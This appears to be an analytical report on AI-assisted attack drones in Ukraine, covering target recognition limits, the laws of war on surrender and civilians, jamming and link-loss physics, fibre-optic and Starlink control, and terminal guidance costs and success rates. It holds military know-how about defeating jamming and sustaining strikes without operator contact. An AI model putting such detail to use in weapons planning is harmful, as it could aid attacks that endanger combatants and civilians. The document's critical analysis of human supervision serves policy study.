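The hardware can be very cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module that steers a drone to a marked target. A 2025 CSIS study puts its cost at about $50 to $100, including the camera. At the time, the company was still testing software that would find targets by itself, and Ukrainian forces used onboard AI mainly for basic recognition and tracking. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 percent of the number it built that year. The share may well have grown since.

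A narrow model can only sort objects into the categories its developers gave it, so it may assign an unfamiliar vehicle to the closest category or miss it altogether. An enemy can exploit this weakness with decoys. CSIS says that AI can help identify decoys and camouflage, but that inflatable tanks and false artillery positions confuse both software and people. The side that adapted most recently probably has the advantage.

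### From recognising a shape to judging a person

The Ukrainian recognition module ZIR can sort what it sees into types such as infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, according to CSIS. These categories describe what something looks like, but whether an attack is legal also depends on who people are and what they are doing. The Geneva Conventions' 1977 protocol on international conflicts prohibits attacks on soldiers who clearly show that they intend to surrender, or who are incapacitated by wounds, as long as they don't fight or try to escape. It also protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and requires attackers to presume that someone is a civilian if there is doubt.

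Two people who look the same on camera may differ in legal status, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. In Ukraine, a soldier may have to signal surrender clearly to a drone. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw drones but no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield until the moment of surrender.

A gesture is also very small in a drone's picture. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide. At a distance of 100 metres, each pixel covers about 6 centimetres, so a standing person is about 30 pixels tall and a raised hand is less than 2 pixels wide. Software often shrinks the picture to save time and memory. *SDG-Track* reports that, on an Orin Nano, the smallest recognition program it tested could process about 121 reduced images a second but only 24 at full resolution. The largest ran out of memory at full resolution. But if the picture is shrunk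 to 640 pixels wide, the person is only about 10 pixels tall and the hand is smaller than a pixel. A zoom lens would show the person in more detail but less of the surroundings.

A vision-language model could in principle analyse a person's posture and surroundings together, but the models that fit on small boards are slow and make many mistakes. Liao and colleagues tested one with two billion parameters. On an Orin Nano, it took an average of 5.6 seconds to answer a question about a picture, while the whole computer drew 13.5 watts. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 112 metres in that time. Running the model on a Raspberry Pi with an accelerator halved the power draw but took 9.7 seconds.

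The model answered only 60 to 64 percent of 25 checkable questions correctly. Many of the questions were about simple details, such as the number of objects, their colours or the text on a sign. Newer models may do better than this one, which dates from 2024, but judging whether someone is surrendering is harder than identifying such details.

The wait for an answer is a bigger problem than the energy the computer uses. One answer on the Orin Nano took about 78 joules, enough to keep the example drone in the air for a sixth of a second. Hovering for the 5.6 seconds the answer took would use more than 30 times as much energy. Most of the delay comes from writing out a full answer. A one-word answer would take about 0.8 seconds, but it could just as easily be wrong.

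### Limits of hardware, data and method

Some of these limits will ease as computers and software improve. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports that better software made one model produce text about eight times faster on the same board. A delay of several seconds may therefore soon fall below one second.

Speed alone does not improve judgement. In tests by Liao and colleagues, the same vision-language model took from 5.6 to 22.8 seconds per answer, depending on the computer, but its accuracy was almost unchanged and it mostly gave the same wrong answers. Better hardware improves judgement only if it lets the drone run a better model, which usually needs more memory.

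A better model also needs suitable training data. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) finds that most aerial datasets contain few pictures at night or in rain, fog or snow. Many also come from a narrow range of places, such as Chinese cities or a single American university campus. Ukraine has collected much wartime footage of military vehicles. Pictures of people surrendering are presumably much rarer, and someone has to label each one correctly before a model can learn from it.

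Other problems come from the method itself. The drone in *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* could run models with up to seven billion parameters, but the system could not reliably identify the fifth-nearest tree. Legal status may also depend on facts that no computer can find in the picture alone, such as whether villagers have left an area or whether a man with a long tube is a plumber or is armed. A human operator may not know these facts either, but can ask someone, remember a briefing or decide to wait.

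Highly accurate software can still make serious errors. Butler and colleagues note that 99.9 percent accuracy may be catastrophic in flight control. In targeting, the danger is greater when most people in view are civilians. Suppose a program classifies 2,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants, and is correct for 99 percent of each group. It will label 99 combatants and 19 civilians as combatants, so about one in six of the people it marks for attack will be a civilian.

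### Which way a small computer pushes

A drone that has lost its link needs little computing power to follow a target that someone has already marked, but far more to choose one well. When the onboard computer is small, armies therefore have a reason to leave the choice of target to a person, even if the link may fail.

An army may still use a weapon that judges targets poorly. A crude recognition program can run on a cheap board, and a commander may accept its errors, especially where few civilians seem to remain. The drones most likely to act alone may also be among the worst at judging targets, because small, low-flying drones lose their communication links easily and can carry only small computers. A large aircraft with a satellite link has room for a powerful computer, but it can usually stay in contact with a person and so has less need to decide for itself.

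## How the link to the operator is lost and what it costs to keep

An operator usually steers a small drone over two radio links. The control link carries commands to the drone, the video link carries the camera picture back, and the operator needs both to supervise the drone.

The video link usually fails before the control link. Commands take perhaps 10 kilobits a second, while a modest digital video stream takes about 2 megabits. A receiver needs a certain amount of energy to read each bit, so with similar equipment the video link needs about 200 times as much received power. Because signal strength falls with the square of the distance, the control link could in principle reach about 14 times as far. An order to abort might therefore still get through after the video fails. So might a still picture, though at 10 kilobits a second one compressed to 20 kilobytes would take 16 seconds to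 arrive.

### Losing the operator and losing GPS

Jamming can also block the signals from GPS and similar satellites, which a drone uses to work out its position. GPS signals are very easy to block because the satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. An equally powerful jammer 10 kilometres from the drone would reach it with a signal about 4 million times stronger.

A drone that loses GPS can no longer determine its position, but a pilot with a working video link can still steer it by roads and rivers. The FPV drones that Jajcay's team flew had no satellite receiver. A drone that has GPS but no link to its operator can fly home or continue to preset coordinates, but nobody can see what is there when it arrives.

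An article from the Modern War Institute at the U.S. Military Academy distinguishes losing GPS from losing the link to the operator. It suggests replacing GPS with motion sensors and software that maps the surroundings, and replacing the operator with instructions that the drone falls back on when the link fails. A manufacturer who says that a drone "works under jamming" may mean that it can work without GPS or without the operator. Software that replaces GPS does navigation that relied on satellites, so it doesn't take any decision away from a person.

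### Why links often fail just before impact

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver is using. It works if the noise is strong enough compared with the wanted signal at the receiver. A transmitter of power P spreads its signal over an ever larger sphere, so the strength at distance d is P/(4πd²). If one of two equally powerful transmitters is ten times closer to the receiver, its signal arrives 100 times stronger.

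Suppose an operator flies a drone towards a target 10 kilometres away, and a jammer beside the target transmits at the same power as the operator. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals at equal strength. At one kilometre from the target, the jammer's signal is 81 times stronger than the operator's, and at 100 metres it is about 9,800 times stronger. At 20 metres a second, the drone covers the 900 metres between those two points in 45 seconds.

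That jammer mainly threatens the control link, because the command receiver is on the drone. The video receiver is with the operator, about as far from the jammer as from the drone, so being close to the target doesn't help the jammer there. But a jammer that runs off a vehicle's engine can still threaten the video link, because it can transmit with far more power than a small drone.

An operator on the ground can also turn up the power of the control link, but the drone cannot do the same for video. If its transmitter draws 10 watts, a hundredfold increase would take 1,000 watts, more than twice what the 3-kilogram example quadcopter needs to hover. Frequency hopping is a defence that takes less power. The transmitter and receiver switch together between many channels in an order that the enemy doesn't know, so a jammer has to spread its power over all of them. With 100 equal channels, this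 cancels the advantage of a jammer that is ten times closer to the drone than the operator is.

Both armies in Ukraine have moved partly in this direction. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, describes a gradual move from analogue video to digital links with frequency hopping. FPV radios also use a much wider range of frequencies than in 2023, and there are too few jammers along the front to cover the whole range. Gosselin-Malo's *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (2025) describes operators watching for momentary gaps in the jamming.

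The curve of the Earth can also cut a link. Radio waves at the frequencies that drones use travel in nearly straight lines, although the air bends them slightly downwards. Over smooth ground, two antennas at heights h₁ and h₂, in metres, can reach each other up to a distance in kilometres of:

d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

An operator with a 10-metre mast can reach a drone 100 metres up from about 54 kilometres away. When the drone descends to 2 metres, the range falls to about 19 kilometres. A drone 30 kilometres away loses contact when it drops below the horizon, at a height of about 17 metres. If it dives steeply at 20 metres a second, it is out of contact for less than a second, but if it flies the last kilometre at the same speed and a height of 10 metres, it is out of contact for 50 seconds.

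Trees, hills and buildings usually block the signal sooner. If a row of 15-metre trees stands just in front of the target, a drone 10 kilometres from the same mast loses line of sight at a height of about 15 metres. The link may last a little longer because some of the signal bends over the treetops. A radio-controlled drone loses contact almost at once inside a building or cellar.

In all these cases, the operator loses contact during the last seconds of the attack, when someone may still walk into view. Onboard software can then take over and steer the drone to a marked target. But jamming doesn't always begin near the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who said in 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead. Ukrainian drones then struggled to stay connected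 after launch, and software that only guides the final approach can't help a drone that never gets near its target.

### Turning the radio off

A crew may also cut the link deliberately, because anyone with a suitable receiver can detect a radio transmission. The video signal reveals the drone, and the control signal reveals its operator, who is usually the more valuable target. Analogue video was especially revealing. A soldier told Molloy that a portable receiver tuned to the right frequency would show the drone's own picture and so its intended target. Encryption hides the picture but does not prevent the transmission from being detected.

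Radio silence can be partial. A drone with its video transmitter switched off can still receive an order to abort, but the operator has no video to show when one is needed and must transmit to send it. A crew could also have the drone send video for only ten seconds, once it reaches the target area. Either way, the crew gives up some supervision to stay hidden. This is the army's own choice rather than the result of enemy jamming, although a crew that expects shelling within minutes of transmitting may feel forced into it.

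Saving energy is rarely a good reason to stop a flying drone from transmitting. Turning off a 10-watt video transmitter would add about 24 seconds to the example quadcopter's 18.4-minute flight. A 10-watt computer doing the operator's job instead would use up the whole saving. The winged version needs much less power to stay up, so turning off the transmitter would add five to six minutes, still less than a tenth of its flight.

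On the ground, a 10-watt transmitter that ran constantly would cut the drone's wait from 28 hours to less than 10, as much as a 10-watt computer does. If the drone transmitted for only six seconds each minute, it could wait for almost 24 hours. A person could then check the road once a minute, though a fast car might pass between checks.

### Steering through a glass fibre

A drone can avoid jamming by not using radio. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre, about as thin as a human hair, that unwinds as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre as light, so a jammer has no radio signal to disrupt. The horizon and trees don't block the link either, so a pilot can fly the drone down a staircase or through a tunnel.

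Fiber-optic cables improve supervision. Braszko (2025), in *Fiber Optic Drones*, written for the U.S. Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, notes that the picture is clear and arrives almost without delay, which helps the operator tell real vehicles from decoys. The operator also keeps that picture until impact. Because the drone emits almost nothing, the crew can watch it without breaking radio silence. However, the cables can still reveal the crew's position, because they glint in the light and the enemy can trace several of them back to one launch spot.

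The main drawback of a fibre link is its weight. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that a spool weighs more than a kilogram, and The Moscow Times (2025) reports that one can weigh up to 5 kilograms. These figures are consistent with the weight of the fibre itself. Standard coated fibre is a quarter of a millimetre thick and weighs roughly 67 grams a kilometre, so 15 kilometres of it weighs about one kilogram, and 50 kilometres weighs more than the example drone.

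With a one-kilogram spool of fibre, the example quadcopter would have about 6.4 minutes of flight left at a target 10 kilometres away, compared with 10.5 without one. This allows for the weight the drone sheds as the fibre unwinds. In practice, designers fit a larger frame, stronger motors and a bigger battery. The Kyiv Independent reports that the resulting drone is slower, less manoeuvrable and easier to shoot down than an ordinary FPV drone.

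Accounts differ on how often the cable snags. Braszko says drones flying at high speed can unwind it without tangling, even in forests. But one of Molloy's interviewees described Russian fibre-optic drones slowing among the trees in Russia's Kursk region to protect their cables, which gave Ukrainian soldiers time to shoot the drones with shotguns. Both accounts may be right, since a pilot can't always fly fast through a forest. A long cable also drags on the drone, the propellers can cut it, and the crew can't wind it back in.

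Poor manufacturing causes further losses. The fibre has no protective sheath, and one kink or badly wound layer can ruin a spool. A drone crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that the crew's vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. In CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*, a Ukrainian soldier praises the drones' performance but complains about how long they take to prepare.

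### How far the cable has spread

Armies have guided missiles by wire for decades, but long spools of fibre used to be too expensive for a disposable drone. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy it had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Molloy dates the first documented Russian use of these drones in Ukraine to March 2024, while 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) puts it in 2023.

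Russia first relied heavily on these drones in Kursk, which Ukrainian troops had entered in August 2024. According to the Atlantic Council, the drones helped make Ukraine's position there unsustainable, and Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in the region, many of them supply trucks and personnel carriers. Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025.

Ukraine then expanded its own production. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that Ukraine's central procurement agency supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, about an eighth of the nearly three million FPV drones the country is thought to have built that year. This is consistent with a Ukrainian officer's estimate in January 2026 that fibre-optic models made up at most 15 percent of all drones along the front. By April 2026 the agency had delivered more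 than 92 percent of the previous year's total, a rate of over a million a year.

The highest reported share of fibre-optic drones is in Ukraine's National Guard, where they made up 70 percent of the drones used in September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). This doesn't show that the whole army has changed as much. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by 404 Media wrote in May that crews were using fibre less than before because it had become so expensive. Supply varies widely between units, so both statements could be accurate.

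Figures for Russia are less consistent. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* says Russia consumed nearly 60 million kilometres of fibre in 2025. But 404 Media reports that exports of fibre-optic cable to Russia peaked at about 720,000 kilometres in November of that year. Even 12 months at that rate would total less than 9 million kilometres. Unless the export figure counts cables with several fibres each, the higher estimate looks far too high. At 20 kilometres a drone, the peak month's exports would supply about 36,000 drones. The maker of one Russian model says Russia produces as many as 50,000 such drones a month.

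The cables are also getting longer. The usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, but Molloy reports flights of 40 to 50 kilometres and Russian attempts to reach 65. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, found reels of 70, 80 and 100 kilometres on sale in Russia. At 67 grams a kilometre, the longest would weigh 6.7 kilograms, far too much for a small quadcopter. A winged drone can carry that weight more easily, and NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) describes Russia's growing use of a fibre-controlled model.

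### Why cable came before machine vision

The Russian and Ukrainian armies were also trying to defeat jamming with machine vision, which lets a drone follow a marked target after it loses contact with its operator. The Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using AI drones at scale as of June 2025. Russian developers had worked on fibre-optic drones in parallel, probably to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw" in May 2025.

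In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, the head of a Ukrainian robotics company recalls that Ukrainian units first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024. Interest had collapsed by June because another company had sold units cheap kits without training anyone to use them. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told the same outlet that fibre-optic control had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting.

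This history is strong evidence against the claim that jamming compels armies to remove people. Russia and Ukraine faced intense jamming, and the first alternative to radio that they fielded in large numbers was cable, which kept a pilot in control from launch to impact. They chose it because it made hits more reliable, apparently not to preserve human supervision, and they could abandon it if software becomes more reliable still.

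### Relay aircraft and satellites

A relay aircraft receives the signal and retransmits it from a height. If the relay flies at 500 metres, its radio horizon for a drone 2 metres above the ground is about 98 kilometres, compared with 19 kilometres for the 10-metre mast. The relay can also get closer to the drone than the operator can. From 2 kilometres away, its signal arrives 25 times stronger than the signal from an identical transmitter 10 kilometres away. Molloy reports that drones have served as relays in Ukraine, both over difficult terrain and where jamming had disrupted radio equipment on the ground.

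But the relay has to stay in the air for as long as the mission lasts. The example quadcopter could stay up for less than 19 minutes, so a winged aircraft suits the job better. The relay also needs a crew, and its transmissions help the enemy find it. Both armies now hunt reconnaissance aircraft with interceptor drones, and losing one relay can cut off every drone that depends on it.

Some drones use existing relays. Molloy describes models with SIM cards that send their data over Ukraine's commercial mobile networks, which works only where there is coverage and the network accepts the card.

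A satellite link avoids the horizon problem because the satellite is overhead. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has a short delay because its satellites orbit low. The older kind of communications satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so sending a picture to the operator and a command back to the drone takes about half a second in total. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 13 metres in that time.

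A satellite terminal can now cost less than a long coil of fibre-optic cable. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs a drone company, told Militarnyi that a Starlink terminal cost about 18,000 hryvnias, or roughly $420, while the fibre for a 35-kilometre coil cost $700. He said an operator could even fly a Starlink drone from a café in Kyiv. Roy Gardiner, an analyst, told 404 Media that Ukraine had recently put Starlink on more of its attack drones and that Russia could not practically jam it.

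The Russian state newspaper Российская газета, in *Командир РФ Варяг рассказал о дронах ВСУ "Баба-яга" на оптоволокне* (2026), relayed a war correspondent's account of a new device said to cut drones off from Starlink over about 20 square kilometres. Even if the device works as described, covering a strip 1,000 kilometres long and 20 kilometres deep would take 1,000 devices. An army that relies on Starlink also depends on a private company that can restrict the service.

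Weight remains a problem for small drones. With a satellite terminal that weighs one kilogram and draws 30 watts, close to the figures for Starlink's smallest model, the example quadcopter has about 3.4 minutes of flight left at 10 kilometres. Unlike a spool of fibre, the terminal doesn't get lighter during the flight.

### When autonomy becomes the cheaper choice

The following table compares the options for the example quadcopter, assuming it cruises at its hovering power. The fibre prices are for a 15-kilometre spool and cover only the fibre. Militarnyi reports that fibre cost $4 to $5 a kilometre before Chinese suppliers raised their prices in early 2026, and has cost $20 to $30 since. The computer can follow a target that a person has marked, but cannot choose one.

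| Equipment | Added load | Minutes left at 10 km | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio | 10 W | 10.1 | Already in the drone's price |
| Radio and a small computer | 200 g and 20 W | 8.1 | $50–150 |
| Fibre-optic spool | 1 kg, falling during flight | 6.4 | $60–75 before the rise, $300–450 after |
| Satellite terminal | 1 kg and 30 W | 3.4 | About $420 |

A computer has always been a lighter way to survive jamming than a spool of fibre, and recently it has also become cheaper. Euromaidan Press quotes an official who puts simple AI targeting at about $150 a drone. That would have bought more than 30 kilometres of fibre at the old prices, but now it buys between 5 and 7.5. Long spools can cost even more per kilometre. The soldier whom 404 Media quotes put a 50-kilometre spool at $2,500, up from $300, and Safronov found the 100-kilometre reel selling for about $4,515.

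A cheaper drone saves money only if it hits often enough. Suppose the drone itself costs $500, as in Jajcay's sorties. When the fibre cost $70, a piloted drone cost $570 and one with a $150 computer instead of fibre cost $650, so the software would have had to hit 14 percent more often than a pilot to break even. With fibre at $300, the piloted drone costs $800, and the software needs to hit only 81 percent as often. Gardiner expects the fibre shortage to speed up at least partial autonomy, and these figures support that.

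So far, though, high prices don't seem to have driven Ukraine away from cable, and its buyers evidently think a dependable link is worth several hundred dollars. The defence ministry changed its contracts so that manufacturers could charge more when fibre became more expensive, and deliveries in early 2026 far outpaced those of the year before. The National Guard reported its 70 percent share months after prices rose.

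Distance may favour autonomy more than price does. Beyond about 50 kilometres, cable becomes heavy and scarce, and a small drone can barely carry a satellite terminal. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads a Ukrainian organisation that trains drone crews, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best at 40 to 120 kilometres, against fixed targets such as radars and air defences. A person can choose such targets before launch. A small drone that hunts moving vehicles at that distance is a harder case, because neither cable nor advance planning works well there.

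Even a perfect link would not solve the shortage of operators. Euromaidan Press reports that a pilot struggles to fly more than five drones at once, so an army that wants to send hundreds together needs either many more pilots or more software. An army that chose software would be giving up supervision mainly to save labour, rather than to withstand jamming.

A drone that has lost contact can also fly back for instructions. In a scenario from the Modern War Institute, jamming cuts off a group of reconnaissance drones, which go on to search areas their operators assigned before launch. When one of them recognises a target on its list, it flies back towards the place where it lost the link, reports the position and receives new orders. If an armed drone lost contact 2 kilometres short of its target, the round trip from the target would take 3 minutes and 20 seconds at 20 metres a second. The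 example quadcopter, with 10.1 minutes to spare, would have time to do that once or twice, but the target might have moved by the time it returned.

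## Terminal guidance: the machine flies the last stretch

Terminal guidance is onboard steering over the last stretch of flight to a target that a person has already marked. Following a marked object takes little computing power, so even a cheap drone can do it. Terminal guidance lets an attack continue when the link to the operator fails just before impact.

### From the mark to the impact

A March 2025 CSIS study describes an attack with the VGI-9, which drone manufacturers called one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. The pilot flies the drone by live video and searches for a target, with an enlarged inset on the screen to help identify it. If jamming breaks up the connection on the way, a cruise mode can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the interference. Once the pilot confirms a target and locks on to it, the drone descends towards the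 selected point by itself. The pilot can still make small corrections with the control stick while the link works.

The Fourth Law's module works in much the same way. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck and flicked one switch. A red square appeared around the truck and the software took over. One program tracked the truck while another flew the drone.

In both cases a person searches for the target, recognises it, selects it and approves the strike, and software only steers the drone to it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions, so a pilot who sees a civilian enter the camera's view can presumably still turn the drone away while the link works, but nobody can abort the strike once the link fails.

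When jamming cuts an ordinary FPV drone's link near the target, the drone usually crashes or misses. A drone with terminal guidance continues the attack and hits something that nobody is watching. The pilot would have lost control to the jammer with or without the guidance.

Older weapons also leave a gap between the decision and the impact. An artillery shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away flies for roughly a minute, and its crew can't call it back. But the shell lands close to where the crew aimed it, while a drone locked onto a truck follows the truck even if it drives into a village.

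The pilot's choice of target can also be imprecise. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, whose guidance software can recognise cars and motorcycles. Mex said the software would adjust to a car from a mark set 2 to 3 kilometres away. This is convenient when there is one car on the road, but if two are close together, the software may in effect select which one to hit.

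### How long the drone flies alone

CSIS reports that recognition software in Ukraine works at up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, twice its average range in combat. The table covers a drone that locks on at 300 metres, 1 kilometre or 2 kilometres and flies at 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary target. The last two columns show how far other people could move before impact.

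| Distance at target lock | Flight time to impact | Distance a pedestrian could walk | Distance a car could drive at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 12 s | 17 m | 170 m |
| 1 km | 40 s | 56 m | 560 m |
| 2 km | 80 s | 112 m | 1,100 m |

These times change if the target is moving. From 1 kilometre, the drone would take 90 seconds to catch a truck driving away at 50 kilometres an hour, but only 26 seconds to reach one approaching at the same speed.

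The unsupervised part of this time depends on where the link fails. According to CSIS, the portable jammers that protect valuable Russian equipment reach 200 to 300 metres. If the link lasts until the drone is 300 metres away, a lock at 1 kilometre gives the pilot 28 seconds to watch and intervene, then 12 seconds in which nobody can stop the drone. A lock at 2 kilometres increases the supervised time to 68 seconds but leaves the final 12 seconds unchanged.

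But hills or a more powerful jammer can cut the link right after the lock, leaving the drone to fly the full 40 or 80 seconds unsupervised. A longer lock range therefore lets an army attack across a much longer stretch without contact, but it also lengthens the part of the flight that a person may be unable to stop.

Even with a working link, signal delay alone may make onboard steering necessary against a fast vehicle, according to CSIS, which mentions delays of two to three seconds. If the delay affects the video, the pilot sees the view from 50 to 75 metres behind the drone's current position, and a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour has moved about 30 to 40 metres since the image was taken.

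### How much the success rate rises

The same CSIS study reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones often takes one or two.

These figures come from interviews, some of them with people who make or buy the systems. They don't come from a controlled trial that compared attacks with and without guidance, using similar crews and targets and the same jamming. The standard for success is also fairly loose, since Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to hit within a "reasonable radius". The drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily in a spot that would destroy it.

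The baseline success rate is uncertain too. Elsewhere in the study, operators put it at 10 to 15 percent for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones and 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. A November 2024 Reuters story, published by the Christian Science Monitor as *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, quotes a Ukrainian official who put most FPV units at 30 to 50 percent and new pilots as low as 10. Guidance that hits 75 percent of the time roughly doubles a skilled pilot's success rate and raises a beginner's more than sevenfold. CSIS's summary of "three to four times" fits only the top of its 10–20 percent range.

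The fall from eight or nine drones per target to one or two doesn't add independent evidence, because it is about what you would calculate from the success rates. If each drone has a 12 percent chance of success, an army needs an average of about eight drones for one hit. At 75 percent, it needs 1.3.

The Reuters story also raises doubts about how reliably the results of guided strikes are known. The official's figure of around 80 percent for AI-guided drones was a prediction made in July 2024. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that had sold more than 15,000 copies of its targeting software, told Reuters that jamming around valuable targets often prevented it from confirming strikes by video. Results are therefore hardest to count when the video fails, which is when terminal guidance is most useful. The company was sure of three destroyed tanks and many hits on supply targets.

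A success rate may also leave out drones that never reach lock-on. Suppose jamming and crashes stop half the drones before lock-on, and 80 percent of the rest hit their targets. A company could truthfully advertise an 80 percent success rate, although only 40 percent of the drones launched would hit.

Manufacturers' claims vary. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, an American quadcopter used in Ukraine, advertises a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent (DroneXL, 2026). The Fourth Law's founder claims only that the company's autonomy module doubles or triples an FPV drone's effectiveness (dev.ua, *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*), which would raise a 15 percent success rate to between 30 and 45 percent. Sellers rarely promise a smaller gain than a research institute reports, and the founder's lower figure may be closer to the average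 result.

Guidance can pay for itself even if the CSIS figures are much too high. The next table uses Jajcay's estimate of $500 for an FPV sortie and adds $150 for guidance, the higher of the two prices from Ukrainian sources.

| Case | Cost per drone | Success rate | Average cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pilot, no guidance | $500 | 10% | $5,000 |
| Skilled pilot, no guidance | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
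| Guidance, CSIS figure | $650 | 75% | $870 |
| Guidance, but half the drones never lock on | $650 | 40% | $1,625 |

The guided drone costs 30 percent more, so it has to hit 30 percent more often to break even. A new pilot's hit rate would have to rise from 10 to 13 percent, and a skilled pilot's from 40 to 52 percent, which is much harder. An army with many inexperienced pilots therefore has a good reason to buy guidance even on fairly weak evidence that it works.

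### Locks that failed

The failures of 2024 and 2025 show why the 70–80 percent figure can't have applied everywhere. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia first used machine vision on the Lancet-3, a loitering munition, in the second half of 2023. In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle but turns away just before impact and hits a pile of debris.

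The cause isn't clear from the footage. The tracker may have switched from the vehicle to something similar nearby. This Lancet hit only rubble, but the same kind of error could send a drone into a bystander, and the pilot would have almost no time to correct it.

Other published footage shows Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers. Armies choose what to publish, so the videos don't show how often Lancets fail. In February 2024, Western experts were already questioning how reliably the Lancet recognised objects.

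Ukrainian developers had similar trouble. The manufacturer who called machine vision "raw" in May 2025 said that quadcopters using it struggled to follow moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Two months earlier, CSIS had reported an average recognition range of 1 kilometre.

Different cameras could explain much of this disagreement. On a cheap analogue camera with a 60-degree field of view and a picture 700 pixels wide, a truck 7 metres long, seen from the side, would be about 14 pixels long at 300 metres, 8 at 500 metres and 4 at 1 kilometre. On a digital camera with the same field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, it would be about 12 pixels long at 1 kilometre. Zoom, weather and the type of target also matter, so a range given without these details is little help in judging what an ordinary drone can do.

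Companies' claims about moving targets depend just as much on conditions. CSIS reports that the ZIR module can hit vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour, with a precision of about 90 centimetres, and that the VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Those figures may be right for a truck on an open road, but they don't establish what happens when it passes behind trees or another vehicle.

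The manufacturer who criticised the quadcopters also said that terminal guidance normally worked on winged drones flying longer distances. Part of the difficulty with quadcopters was getting them close enough to a target.

### From FPV drones to the Hornet

Terminal guidance spread quickly after that. Pavlov and Hunder reported that by November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range winged drones. Axe argues that it largely solved the jamming problem that had frustrated Jajcay. That seems too strong for short-range drones, since Vivdych reported that Ukraine's National Guard was still relying mostly on fibre-optic cable in September 2026.

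The stronger case is what Ukrainians call "middle strike", attacks on targets about 35 to 300 kilometres behind the front. The best-known drone in this campaign is the Hornet, a winged loitering munition made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) puts its price at around $5,000 with a Starlink terminal on board.

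Ukraine reportedly used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in the three months to early September, about 110 a day, and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Both claims come from one unnamed defence source, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but they fit other accounts of a very large campaign.

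The number of Hornets can't be reliably turned into a hit rate. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) cites 130 analyst-identified strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. That count covers an earlier month, one kind of target and only the strikes that analysts could find. Dividing it by the number of Hornets would make the Hornet look far worse than it probably is.

*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) gives the most detailed public description of how a Hornet attacks, based partly on Russian examinations of wreckage. The drone cruises at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour and can reach 200 in a dive. It locks on from an average of 300 to 500 metres, so the flight after lock-on would last between 5 and 18 seconds, depending on the distance and speed.

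The Hornet can fly for more than an hour to reach a road, but some small quadcopters can reportedly lock on to a target from farther away. Its long range has added far more to its need for navigation and communication than to the distance it flies after lock-on.

Shumlianskyi mentions automatic dives that missed because the system didn't allow for small obstacles or because limits on manoeuvring kept the drone from following its target. In some cases a Hornet switched targets and attacked infantry, which Shumlianskyi suggests may be on the drone's list of priority targets. An operator with a working link could equally have switched the target, and an observer on the ground couldn't tell which had happened.

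Not all longer-range drones work this way. In early 2025, CSIS found that the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks refineries more than 1,000 kilometres away, was mainly flown by hand on its final approach. In August 2026, Farrell watched a Ukrainian regiment launch the Zozulia, a petrol-engined drone the size of a small car. Its pilots steer it over satellite internet from a control room that may be anywhere in Ukraine.

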